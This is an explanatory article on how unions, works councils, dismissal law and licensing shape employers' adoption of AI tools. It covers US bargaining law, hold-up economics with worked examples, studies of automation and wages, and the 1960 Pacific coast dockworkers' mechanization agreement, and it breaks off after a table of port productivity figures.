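# Worker power and the adoption of AI in professional work

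## What worker power is and how it can change the effects of a technology

Worker power is the ability of workers, individually or collectively, to win terms that an employer would not otherwise offer. Unions are its best-known source, but elected staff councils, dismissal laws and professional licences also create it. It matters to the study of technology because a machine's effects on workers depend both on what it can do and on decisions about whether to buy it, which work to give it, and how to use the time or money it saves. In the 2020s, workplace technology came to include AI programs that write, summarise, answer customers and produce computer code, so these decisions now affect office and professional staff as well as factory workers.

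Two hypothetical insurance offices buy the same program. Each receives 2,000 claims a day and employs 100 handlers, who settle 20 claims each. The program drafts the decision letters and cuts the time per claim by a fifth, so a handler can now settle 25 a day. In the first office, management decides alone. It now needs only 80 handlers, so it dismisses 20 and leaves pay unchanged. In the second office, management has to bargain with a union. They agree on a six-month trial, no dismissals and a 5% raise. Handlers will use the time saved to telephone customers whose claims have run into problems.

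A year later, with the same software, the first office has 80 jobs and the second has 100. The first settles 25 claims per employee per day and the second still settles 20, though it also provides a telephone service that the first does not. Measured in old salaries, the first payroll is 80 and the second is 105. The second firm therefore does as well as the first only if the telephone service is worth 25 of those salaries a year to it, for example by keeping customers. If it is worth less, the agreement has moved money from the owners to the staff, and a rival that runs its office the first way can undercut the firm. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that a rise in output per worker can lead to higher wages, lower prices, shorter hours, bigger profits or fewer jobs. Bargaining helps decide which of these happens,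 as do competition, ownership, taxes and the demand for labour.

### Four sources of worker power

A collective agreement is a binding contract between a union and an employer or group of employers that sets pay and conditions for a defined group of employees, called the bargaining unit. It can contain almost anything the two sides will accept, including clauses on software. Which firms it binds depends on who signs it and on national law. An agreement signed by a single firm, as is usual in the United States, does not bind that firm's competitors. If an employers' association signs, the agreement generally binds the association's members, and in some countries, including France, the government routinely extends industry agreements to firms that never signed.

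A works council is a body elected by all employees of a workplace. It has the right to be informed and consulted and, on some matters, to refuse consent. These rights are set by law, so employees do not have to strike for them. German works councils have some of the strongest rights.

Dismissal protection is law that requires employers to have an accepted reason, follow a procedure or pay compensation before dismissing someone. An employee can use it without a union or support from colleagues, but usually only in court after losing the job.

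An occupational licence is the legal permission required to do a certain kind of work. The requirement applies to more than a worker's own employer. For example, a rule that only lawyers may give legal advice constrains a law firm, its competitors, and a software company that wants to sell advice directly to the public.

Workers with scarce skills also have power. A programmer whom three companies want to hire can refuse to work with a tool, or demand more pay for using it. This power lasts only as long as the shortage, whereas the four legal sources of power can last through a bad job market.

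### Five things that worker power can change

Workers with power can affect whether an employer adopts a tool, how fast, for which tasks, who loses work, and who gets the gains. A union can ask for job guarantees without opposing AI, though public argument tends to confuse the two. Few American unions oppose AI. Most want a say in how employers deploy it, according to *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025). The American Federation of Teachers has joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in a $23 million programme to train teachers in AI. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, come closer to contesting adoption. They and their allies twice got a bill through the California legislature to ban self-driving trucks without a human aboard, but the governor vetoed it both times.

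A limit on one of the five outcomes can leave the others unrestricted. *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), an overview by Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working life, describes several European agreements that show this. Ireland's agreement for public servants for 2024 to 2026 commits the unions to cooperate with AI and automation, which if anything speeds adoption. A Belgian national agreement from 1983 requires employers to inform staff representatives in writing, and consult them, when investing in new technology with large effects on work. Consulting the representatives can slow a purchase but does not give them a veto. In Denmark, the cleaning platform Hilfr still uses algorithms to manage its cleaners, but a 2024 agreement requires it to explain and justify the algorithms' decisions, and the union can challenge them through the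 country's system for labour disputes.

A rule against dismissals protects people who already have jobs, but not people the employer would have hired next year. Klarna, a payments company, shows how far an employer can reduce its staff by not hiring. In late 2024 its chief executive announced that the firm had stopped hiring a year earlier and that AI was doing the work of hundreds of staff. According to *December 15, 2024* (2024), a news digest on the labour-law blog OnLabor, headcount had fallen 22%.

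The five outcomes also affect each other. A guarantee against dismissals reduces the savings from a tool and may deter an employer from buying it, but it may also make staff willing to show the employer where the tool would help. A firm may invest less if it expects its workers to claim a large share of the gains after it has paid for the system, a problem that economists call hold-up.

### Telling the effect of a rule from the effect of a tool

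An office with a strong union and no AI is weak evidence that the union kept the AI out, because the AI may be bad at the work. Three kinds of evidence would better support the claim that an institution, rather than the technology, decided the outcome, though each can mislead: the same tool has different effects under different rules, a tool that works is withdrawn or never used, or use changes when the rule changes.

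The most common evidence comes from comparing the same technology under different rules, and most of these comparisons involve industrial robots. In the studies that Marciniak reviews, American districts with more exposure to robots lost jobs and pay. In Germany, robots displaced factory workers, but total local employment did not fall in the same way because services absorbed the change and fewer young people entered manufacturing. In Japan, cheaper robots raised employment. Economists who studied the German case suggested that unions and works councils explain the gap between Germany and the United States, but *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* (Cazes, 2023), a chapter for the OECD, notes that they offered no direct evidence. The Japanese result has a simpler explanation in demand, since firms with cheaper robots produced more and needed more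 people. The same could happen in the first insurance office. If it received 2,500 claims a day instead of 2,000, it would have work for all 100 handlers even without a union.

Organised workplaces also differ from others before any tool arrives. They are often larger, and their staff cost more. American workers under a union contract earn 12.8% more on average than their peers in non-union workplaces, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Workers' resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*, and expensive labour is a reason to automate. A simple comparison could therefore show either more or less automation in organised workplaces, and studies have found both. Cazes cites one study that links higher union membership to fewer robots across OECD countries. Another links German works councils to less automation, except in workplaces where many people do physically demanding jobs.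 A third finds more robots and more data analytics in European workplaces with employee representation. Causation may also run the other way, since robots can reduce the workforce that a union represents. Cazes found no econometric study of this relationship for AI.

Cazes's evidence on AI is correlational. In an OECD survey of manufacturing and finance in seven countries, the share of workers who said AI had improved health and safety was 9 percentage points higher in companies that consulted staff about new technology than in those that did not. Consultation may lead to better systems. But considerate employers may both consult staff and buy carefully, or people may think better of a system when they have been asked about it. The companies being compared may also use different AI systems. Research that Cazes cites suggests that workplaces with employee representation have more complex jobs,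 which are harder to monitor, and that this leads employers to choose different systems.

An employer's withdrawal of a working tool, or refusal ever to use it, seems to be better evidence because it ties a decision to a rule in a single place, but only if the tool did work. Employers also drop software because it makes mistakes, costs more than expected or annoys customers, and a manager may find it convenient to blame the union. Ruling this out requires a record of how well the tool did the job and, ideally, a similar employer that had no such rule and kept the tool. The absence of a technology is even harder to interpret. The Teamsters' bill was vetoed, so it cannot be credited with keeping driverless trucks off Californian roads, however few there were.

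The most convincing evidence that a workplace rule affects adoption comes from comparing workplaces where the rule changed with workplaces that had the same tools available over the same months and whose rules did not change. If an employer starts using a program in the month that an agreement expires, the agreement probably mattered. The comparison is still needed because AI tools improve so fast that use would rise in most offices over any given year, whatever happened to the rules. Timing can also mislead because employers act early on changes they expect, and unions sometimes give up a rule only when it no longer constrains anyone.

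### How many workers have this power

The second insurance office would be unusual in the United States. Unions represented 16.5 million American workers in 2025, or 11.2% of all employees, according to government figures reported by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions. This count includes everyone whose terms of employment are set by a collective agreement, whether or not they have joined the union. Members alone made up 10.0% of employees. Coverage was 36.4% in the public sector and 6.8% in the private sector.

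Collective agreements covered an average of 32% of employees across the OECD in 2019, down from 46% in 1985, according to Cazes. Coverage varies widely within Europe, from nearly all employees in Austria, France and Italy to roughly half in Germany and a small minority in Poland.

Few of these agreements deal with AI. WageIndicator's *Collective bargaining practices on AI and algorithmic management in European services sectors* reports the figure usually cited for Europe, which comes from a 2024 survey of service-sector unions. Of 90 responses, 20% (about 18 unions) reported an agreement that addressed AI at company or sector level, 69% had none and 11% did not know of any. Because the figure counts unions, not workers, a clause at one mid-sized firm counts the same as one for a whole industry. The survey's 42% figure for unions already in talks on AI includes discussions well short of bargaining.

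National counts in Eurofound's overview show a similar pattern. In Spain, 110 of 1,773 agreements in 2023, about 6%, regulated new technology of any kind. In France, the share of company agreements that mention AI doubled between 2018 and 2023. Of the agreements that mention AI, 34.7% also deal with employment, compared with 3.9% of all company agreements. This suggests that French negotiators have jobs in mind when they discuss AI, though an agreement that mentions AI does not necessarily limit its use.

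### The duty to bargain over technology in American law

The National Labor Relations Act requires private-sector employers in the United States to bargain with their employees' union, where one exists, over wages, hours and other terms of employment. Whether that duty covers a decision to introduce new technology depends on the kind of decision. In *Fibreboard Corp. v. Labor Board* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court required a manufacturer to bargain before giving its own employees' work to an outside contractor. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the Court required a company that ended its contract with a nursing home to bargain only over the effects on staff. It held that, in cases of that kind, employers must bargain over the decision itself only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

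The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, explains in *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* that an employer may change the "scope and direction" of its business without bargaining over the change. The employer may not treat subcontracting as such a change when it merely replaces one group of workers with another to do the same work under similar conditions. AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. An insurer that uses a program to settle the same claims for the same customers is close to the subcontracting case, if a program can count as a "group of workers". An insurer that closes its claims office and relaunches as an app can argue that it has changed direction. Many projects do some of both, and the NLRB warns that the line can be hard to draw. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union with many telecom and call-centre members,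 advises its locals in *Identifying and Addressing AI in the Workplace* (2026) to demand bargaining over whether and how the employer introduces a tool, or over its consequences, depending on their contract and the technology.

Bargaining over the decision to adopt a tool happens while the employer can still choose another tool or none. Bargaining over the effects happens after the employer has chosen, and covers such things as severance pay, retraining and transfers. Neither gives the union a veto. The two sides must negotiate in good faith but need not agree, and if talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer may impose its last offer, according to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*. A clause already in a contract is much stronger because the employer cannot change it without the union's consent while the contract runs. Unions have won clauses that limit surveillance and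 protect workers against displacement, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026.

A union can also sign away its right to bargain, often through a clause that reserves certain decisions to management. In December 2024 the Board restored a strict reading of these clauses, under which an employer may act alone only where the union has clearly and specifically waived its right to bargain. The case, which OnLabor summarises, concerned security cameras that an employer put on its rubbish trucks without bargaining. *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026), an August 2026 memorandum from the Board's General Counsel, who acts as its chief prosecutor, says the Board should return to its 2019 rule, which made waivers easier for employers to show. In September the Board's enlarged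 Republican majority overturned a precedent for the first time, on a different subject, as Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported. Contracts written before about 2023 seldom mention AI, so if the Board also reversed its position on waivers, a general clause about equipment or methods of work might be enough to let an employer introduce AI without bargaining.

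## The economics of bargaining over a new technology

Hold-up is the main theoretical reason to expect worker power to slow the adoption of technology. An employer that expects to keep too little of the gain will not buy a tool, even if the tool would earn more than it costs. But worker power could also speed adoption, because when workers have won high pay, an employer can gain by replacing them with a machine that does the job no better.

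### Hold-up step by step

Suppose a firm can spend $1.0 million on a system that will bring in $1.5 million over its life, a net gain of $0.5 million. The cost is sunk, which means the firm cannot recover it by cancelling or reselling. Once the system is running, the union asks for a raise. Because the cost is sunk, the two sides bargain over the whole $1.5 million, which the firm would forgo if the staff refused to work with the system. If the workers are strong enough to win 40% of it, or $0.6 million, the firm keeps $0.9 million and is $0.1 million worse off than if it had not bought the system. A manager who foresees this does not buy it, so the workers get no raise and nobody gets the $0.5 million gain.

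The firm invests only if (1 − b)S is at least K, where K is the sunk cost, S is what the system brings in and b is the share that workers capture afterwards. The firm therefore behaves as if the system cost K/(1 − b), which is $1.67 million here. Grout (1984) set out the classic version of the model in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, and showed that without binding contracts the implicit cost of capital is higher than its purchase price and rises with the union's power.

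A binding deal made before the purchase solves the problem. If the two sides agree to split the net gain of $0.5 million in the same 60:40 proportion, the firm gets $0.3 million and the workers get $0.2 million. The firm buys the system, and both sides gain. Printers and dockworkers made deals of this kind when they sold employers the right to automate.

A union may not always want such a deal. In this example the firm breaks even when workers capture a third of the gain. A union that could capture only 30% would not deter the purchase, and it would get $0.45 million by waiting to bargain until after the purchase, compared with $0.15 million from a binding split of the net gain. Above one third, the firm stops buying and the union does better by committing itself in advance. Grout found that, in the general model, the lack of binding contracts always lowers profits but hurts the union only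 if its strength exceeds a similar critical level. So a moderately strong union may prefer not to commit itself, at least if it considers one purchase at a time, but an employer that has lost most of the gain once will be slower to buy the next tool.

An agreement on how to share the gains from a new system also has to last as long as the system does. If the system lasts ten years and the contract three, the union can renegotiate the split in the fourth year, and the employer knows this when it decides whether to invest. Trust can reduce this problem, since the two sides will bargain again. Buying in stages can also help, because the firm can try a system in one office and extend it only if the union agrees to terms that leave the firm a profit.

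### Software that the firm can cancel

Firms rent many AI tools by the month or year, which weakens hold-up. Suppose $0.9 million of the $1.0 million is a subscription the firm can cancel, and only $0.1 million is sunk, in connecting the system to the firm's records and training staff to use it. When the union asks for its share, the firm can now threaten to cancel and save the $0.9 million. That leaves $0.6 million to bargain over. Workers get 40% of this, or $0.24 million. The firm gets $0.36 million, and after subtracting the $0.1 million it has already spent, it gains $0.26 million, so it buys the system.

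| Arrangement | Firm buys? | Firm's gain | Workers' gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.0 million sunk, bargaining afterwards | No | 0 | 0 |
| $1.0 million sunk, binding deal beforehand | Yes | $0.30 million | $0.20 million |
| $0.1 million sunk, $0.9 million cancellable, bargaining afterwards | Yes | $0.26 million | $0.24 million |

Compared with a binding deal, hold-up costs the firm b times the sunk part of the price. This cost is $0.04 million with the subscription and $0.40 million without it. In this example, the firm would still buy as long as the sunk part was below $0.75 million.

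Some AI adoption involves more than renting a tool, though. A firm that builds its own system, or reorganises a department around someone else's, sinks a good deal of money and management time into it. Cancelling is also harder once staff have forgotten the old way of working. The supplier, which can then raise its fee, may be a bigger threat to the firm than the union is.

The problem also depends on what the union can see. In Gul's *Unobservable investment and the hold-up problem* (2001), a buyer can invest before bargaining with a seller who makes all the offers. The buyer invests efficiently if the seller cannot see the investment and can revise its offers quickly. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) shows that secrecy is less reliable when bargainers want a reputation for stubbornness. In this model, a producer decides in private whether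 to adopt a cheaper technology and then bargains with a customer. The producer adopts too rarely and agreement comes late if and only if the benefit from adopting is large enough. The model is not about unions, but unions and employers who bargain with each other every few years have an obvious interest in looking stubborn. If it carries over, bargaining could delay the most valuable tools the longest. It also suggests a drawback to the information rights that staff representatives seek, since staff who know how much a tool saves know how much there is to claim.

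Finally, a firm that fears hold-up may prefer tools that replace its staff to tools that assist them. If a program helps 100 insurance handlers work faster, all 100 can ask for a share of the gain, whereas nobody is left to bargain once a program has replaced them all.

### Automation aimed at well-paid work

High pay gives the firm a second reason to prefer replacement. Suppose a worker earns 50 and could earn 40 in the next best job. The difference of 10 is a worker rent, which may come from a union contract, a licence, or an employer that pays above the going rate to discourage people from slacking or leaving. If a tool can do the job for 45, the firm buys it and saves 5, while the worker moves to the other job and loses 10. Together they are 5 worse off. This is a net loss rather than a transfer between them, because the economy spends 45 on a tool to free a worker who produces 40 elsewhere.

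This is an extreme case of so-so automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly. Here it lowers it.

Suppose now that the firm has to pay 8 for each worker it displaces, as severance or for retraining. The tool then costs it 53, so it keeps the worker at 50. A better tool that costs 30 would cost 38 with the charge. The firm still buys it, and should, because doing so frees a worker to produce 40 elsewhere. The ideal charge is 10, the size of the rent. With a charge of 8, the firm still buys a tool that costs 41, which wastes 1. With a charge of 15, it rejects a tool that costs 38, which would have added 2. A flat ban on replacing people stops good tools as well as bad ones, so it matters a great deal whether workers use their power to set a price for displacement or to forbid it.

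The worker could also take a pay cut. At a wage of 44, the firm would rather keep the worker than buy the tool at 45, and the worker would rather stay than leave for 40. The wasteful purchase happens only if something prevents this bargain, such as a national pay scale or a manager's fear that people on lower pay will work less hard. A union can strike this bargain if it negotiates over pay and jobs together, but if it negotiates only over pay, it may keep wages so high that the firm replaces its members.

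### How large the loss has been

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimated how much of this wasteful replacement took place in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and immigrant status, and estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines and software had taken over. Because there are no direct statistics on this, they started from the fall in labour's share of income in 49 industries and kept the part predicted by robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. They assigned that part to the groups that did most of each industry's routine work. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few. When a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another, its average pay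 fell by about 20% relative to the other group's, after adjustment for education, sex and industry.

Automation can lower a group's pay by reducing demand for everyone in it, or by removing the group's best-paid jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo separated these effects by comparing people within each group. In their model, the lowest-paid members earn no rents (pay above what they could earn elsewhere), so a fall in their pay reflects only lower demand. For every 10 percentage points of a group's tasks lost to automation, pay near the bottom of the group fell by about 16%, while pay between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25 to 30%. Pay at the very top fell by about as much as at the bottom, perhaps because some of the best jobs could not be automated.

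A second test measured movement out of jobs that appear to pay rents. These jobs pay more than others do for similar people, workers seldom quit them, and those who lose them take large pay cuts. Groups with more automation moved out of such jobs. Across both tests, the automated jobs had paid between 19% and 45% more than their holders could earn elsewhere, with a central estimate of 35%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used these figures and an assumption about cost savings to estimate the loss to the economy. They calculated that savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the whole period, but the movement of workers into jobs where they produced less offset 2.7 points of this, or 90%. Automation raised average real wages by only 0.5%, compared with 4.5% if no rents had been lost. If the rent was 20% instead of 35%, the loss falls to 60% of the gain. The headline finding that lost rents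 offset 60 to 90% of automation's productivity gains comes from these two cases, so the range is not a margin of error. Their estimate of the rent has a standard error of 12 points, which does not rule out a rent of 50%. At that level, automation would have made the economy less productive.

The assumed cost saving is more questionable than the rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo took a figure of 30% from research on industrial robots and applied it to every industry and every kind of software. In a simplified version of their formula, the share of the gain offset by lost rents is r/((1 + r)c), where r is the rent and c is the cost saving. With r at 35%, that share is 86% if the saving is 30%, but 43% if the saving is 60%. A language model that does a task for a small fraction of a salary would save even more, so lost rents would offset less of the gain.

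The estimate also depends on pay premiums not adjusting enough to save the jobs, which rules out the pay cut to 44 in the example. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their result does not hold where workers and firms bargain efficiently over employment. The evidence that people left high-premium jobs supports their assumption about premiums. The decline of American unions could also have cut the same groups' pay over the same years, even without automation, which would affect the comparison within groups. It is less of a problem for the second test, which holds each job's premium fixed and counts only movement between jobs.

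Even if the estimate is right, it covers rents from every source, so it doesn't isolate the effect of unions. The period it covers also ends before employers had language models.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) reached a much more optimistic result. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output. If the share falls from 60% to 57% while output per worker rises from 100 to 110, the average wage rises from 60 to 62.7. Using data from 12 rich countries, they estimated that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all of them, and that the fall in labour's share accounted for about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their model assumes competitive markets, so workers in it have no rents to lose. They accept that if firms' market power or the extraction of rents caused the fall in labour's share, wages would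 fall too. Their estimate also depends on the units used for capital, because the formula includes the logarithm of capital per hour of work. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the answer.

### The demand that layoffs take from other firms

A third argument does not depend on sunk costs or rents. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that firms automate too much because the workers they lay off are also customers, mostly of other firms. An employer that replaces its staff keeps all of the savings, but only part of the spending those workers cut would have gone to that employer.

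In one model, several identical firms sell the same product. If the wage is 100 and a tool does the same work for 30, each replacement saves the employer 70. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income, from a new job or from benefits, and would have spent half of the unrecovered 70 on the industry's product. Each replacement therefore reduces the industry's sales by 35. With seven firms, the employer that made the cut loses a seventh of this, or 5, and its rivals lose the other 30. The employer gains 65 from the first replacement, while the industry as a whole gains 35.

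Each further task is harder to automate, so firms stop at some point. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative example, each of seven firms automates 65% of its work, although their combined profit would be highest at 35%. Profit per original job is 1.6 higher than it would be without automation, but it would be 6.1 higher if the firms stopped at 35%. The excess automation therefore hurts owners as well as workers. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss of demand, and the excess grows with the number of competitors. More productive AI makes the excess worse, since each firm also hopes to take customers from the others, and they cannot all succeed.

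Bargaining inside one firm cannot correct this. Suppose a union wins severance pay of 20 for each displaced worker at one of the seven firms. That firm automates less, and the severance pay supports some spending. But most of the demand lost through its layoffs is lost to the owners of the other six firms, who are not party to the talks. Those firms' workers still have their jobs and wages, so they have no claim to bring either. Even if a union stopped its own employer from automating at all, the rivals would automate just as much, because in this model each firm's best choice is to automate 65% whatever the others do.

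A pact among the firms would cover the right losses, but it would be hard to keep. If four of the seven agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 50% of their work and the other three would stay at 65%. Each member would gain by automating more than agreed, and the others could not easily see how much it had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation works. In this example, the tax would be 30 for each replaced job.

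Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas dismiss collective bargaining too quickly. Their analysis covers talks between one firm and its own staff, and voluntary pacts between firms, but not an industry-wide collective agreement. By their model's arithmetic, a contract that made all seven firms pay about 32 for each displaced worker would bring automation down to 35%, much as the tax would. The contract would also be enforceable, and in countries such as France the government could extend it to firms that had not signed. Foreign competitors could still undercut it, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recognise as a problem for a tax in one country.

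The argument depends most on the assumption that displaced workers recover less than their old income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, each layoff would add to demand and firms would automate too little. The basic model also assumes a single industry over a single period, with fixed wages and owners who spend none of their profits on the industry's product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax some of these assumptions and find that excess automation usually shrinks but remains. They say that falling profits during mass layoffs would support the theory, but they conceded in March 2026 that displacement had not reached the scale needed to test it.

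Several economists reject the idea that AI could cause a general shortage of demand. *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that extra output always creates income for someone and that prices fall until people can afford what firms produce. Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* makes a similar point about falling prices in reply to a different forecast of a layoff spiral. Neither was answering *The AI Layoff Trap*, in which prices do fall. In that paper's basic model, the industry makes the same quantity of goods however much it automates, and the price drops until everything sells. The objection still has some force, because part of what firms lose when the price drops goes to customers who still have an income, and a calculation in money terms misses their gain.

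The model also leaves out the central bank. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, start from much the same mechanism, in which automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who save more. In their model this causes a slump if policymakers do nothing, but lower interest rates can turn it into a boom. But keeping everyone employed means accepting more inflation in the short run, and interest rates may later reach zero before demand recovers. They suggest employment subsidies or payroll tax cuts to help. If they are right, excess automation from this source is largely a problem for governments and central banks, and a union contract is a roundabout way to deal with it.

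### What firms do after their workers organise

Hold-up implies that firms will invest less when their workers organise, especially in things they cannot resell. A review by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, concludes that excessive union demands have led companies to cut investment, particularly in research and development and in long-lived equipment. Hold-up should be worst for these kinds of spending, since a firm cannot undo them once the money is spent. But the same pattern would appear if unions were strongest in older industries, where firms had fewer new products to develop and less reason to invest in equipment.

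A good test needs firms that were alike before one of them unionised. Because American workers usually choose a union by vote, researchers can compare firms where the union narrowly won with firms where it narrowly lost. A difference of a few votes is close to chance, so the two sets of firms should have had similar prospects. But a union with the support of barely half the staff may be too weak to win much, and the comparison could therefore understate what a strong union does.

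*Labor Unions and AI Investment*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on AI. It studies publicly traded American companies and measures their AI investment by human capital instead of spending on equipment. It compares changes in AI investment and firm value over a long period after unionisation with changes at other firms. This removes the effect of fixed differences between firms, such as being in a cautious industry. Unionisation was associated with more cautious investment in AI, especially in firms where staff felt less secure in their jobs and where AI threatened more of the firm's operations. An earlier version, *From Resistance to Collaboration*, says that unionisation "constrains" AI investment, but the later description of an association suits the study's design better.

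Workers may form a union because they have heard that management plans to cut staff, or because the business is doing badly. A struggling firm might have cut its AI projects anyway, and a comparison over time would wrongly attribute the cut to the union. Measuring AI adoption by counting employees with AI skills picks up firms that build their own systems, but it can miss firms that buy subscriptions for their staff. If hold-up arises mainly from sunk costs, unions should have a larger effect on systems built in-house, and a study using this measure would overstate how much unions slow the use of AI in general.

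Park and colleagues also found that AI investment and firm value were more closely linked in unionised firms, especially where employees took an active part in decisions and were satisfied with their job security. They suggest that union scrutiny improves implementation. Under a simple hold-up model, the link would be weaker in unionised firms, because workers would take a share of the return on each dollar owners invest.

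Another explanation is that a union makes AI appear more valuable without improving any project. Suppose a firm has three possible AI projects that each cost $1.0 million and would bring in $1.2 million, $1.5 million and $2.0 million. Without a union, the firm carries out all three and brings in an average of $1.57 million per project. If a union makes every project harder to carry out, management may pursue only the best one. The average then rises to $2.0 million, but the firm gives up $0.7 million in net gains from the other two. To separate better implementation from the selection of better projects, a study would have to follow the same tool in firms with and without a union.

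### The case against worker power, and the replies

Critics of worker power argue first that it reduces output. When a firm rejects a useful tool because of hold-up, people keep doing work that a machine could do more cheaply. Delay is also costly, especially for AI tools, which go out of date quickly. If the system in the first example earned its $1.5 million evenly over three years and was then obsolete, a six-month delay after the firm had paid for it would cost $0.25 million, half of its net value. A job guarantee can also waste labour. When a tool that costs 30 could replace a worker who would produce 40 elsewhere, keeping the worker in place wastes 10 every year.

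Customers pay for some of this. Of the two insurance offices described earlier, the one that bargained had a payroll of 105 and the other 80, for the same number of claims. If premiums covered only payroll, customers of the first office would pay 31% more and get a telephone service they might not have chosen to buy. Many of those customers earn less than the claims handlers.

The strongest objection on grounds of fairness concerns people outside the firm. A contract that protects existing staff may leave fewer vacancies for applicants, and the Mercatus Center argues that powerful unions can limit job growth this way. *KCTU’s Digital Policy Push Risks Protecting Yesterday’s Jobs* (2026), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, applies the argument to AI in South Korea. The labour ministry there opened regular talks in February 2026 with the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions,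 which has more than a million members, and ITIF warns that protecting existing jobs will hurt future workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo are much more worried about automation, but their model supports part of this case. In it, the high wage in jobs that pay rents deters firms from hiring enough people, and everyone else has to take a worse job. Critics can also blame the rents for the bad automation, because no firm would buy the tool in the earlier example at 45 if the worker earned 40 instead of 50.

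Defenders of worker power can answer many of these objections. Hold-up arises when workers bargain after the firm has committed its money, so the two sides can avoid most of it by agreeing terms beforehand or by having the firm rent the tool. A charge for displacement blocks tools that save the firm money only by eliminating rents, while still allowing worthwhile ones. This defence does not cover unions that insist on fixed staffing levels or refuse a tool outright.

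Removing rents is also difficult, because employers pay some of them voluntarily, to keep experienced people or to get careful work, and these would remain without unions. Employers can also have too much power. A firm that dominates a local labour market may hire fewer people to keep wages down, and Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that this, too, encourages excessive automation. In such a market, a union can raise pay without reducing employment if it does not push the wage too high.

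The critics' argument about prices depends on competition. An insurer with many rivals has to pass its savings on to customers, but one with few rivals can keep most of them, so a union that wins a raise there takes it mainly from the owners. The harm to outsiders matters more or less depending on what happens to people who lose their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses of earnings, so an employer that dismisses staff freely may harm them more than it helps the newcomers it hires. If dismissed workers find similar work within weeks, they lose little, and the case for opening jobs to newcomers is much stronger.

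## Printers and dockworkers: unions that sold the right to automate

In 1960, dockworkers on the US Pacific coast sold their employers the right to automate, and newspaper typesetters in New York did the same in 1974. Both deals expired long ago, so we can see how long the protection lasted and whom it left out. In each case, the two sides agreed on terms before the employers had installed most of the machinery, which is the standard remedy for hold-up. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts instead chose a contract, in force until 2030, that bans some machines and requires a human operator on others.

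### The Pacific coast docks

Before shipping containers, longshoremen (the American word for dockworkers) moved cargo in sacks, boxes and small pallet loads. On the Pacific coast their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won rules that limited how much work employers could get from each man. A load on the ship's hoist could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Eight men worked in the hold where four might have been enough. Cargo that arrived on pallets had to be set down on the dock, and longshoremen often unloaded the pallets and loaded them again.

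The union could enforce these rules because employers had to hire through its hiring halls, a requirement it won in a 1934 strike. It also organised the whole coast, so a shipping line in dispute with it at San Francisco could not avoid the dispute by diverting to Seattle. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, counts more than 20 major port strikes and about 1,300 local stoppages between 1934 and 1948. But high handling costs were driving coastal cargo onto trucks and trains, and the union's leaders feared that the government would intervene. In 1957 they decided to let employers buy out the rules while the rules were still worth something.

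Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers bought the right to change methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men". The minimum crew in the hold fell to four, with two or four more when men moved the cargo by hand. If the two sides disagreed about staffing for a new method, the employer could use its own number until the grievance procedure settled the dispute. The union kept a ban on "speed-up", which the agreement defined as an onerous load on the individual worker. It also kept its claim to the work, since employers could eliminate a dock task but not give it to anyone else.

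In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The annual payments were about 5% of their longshore payroll. Each year, roughly $3 million went to early retirement, lump sums and death benefits, and $2 million backed a guarantee of weekly earnings. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day.

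The fund covered only "present fully registered" men. Men with class B registration, who had second call on jobs, got nothing from it, and neither did anyone who joined later. The earnings guarantee applied only if hours fell because of the new methods, not because of a slump in trade. It never paid out, because average hours stayed above the guaranteed 35 a week. In 1966 the unused money was divided among 8,726 men, who received $1,223 each.

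Keesling's figures, which come from the employers' association, show why the guarantee went unused, and how badly timed it was.

| Year | Tons per hour of labour | Hours worked (millions) | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 0.84 | 23.8 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 1.17 | 26.7 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1969 | 1.63 | 24.3 | $6.49 | $3.97 |
| 1977 | 4.70 | 12.0 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

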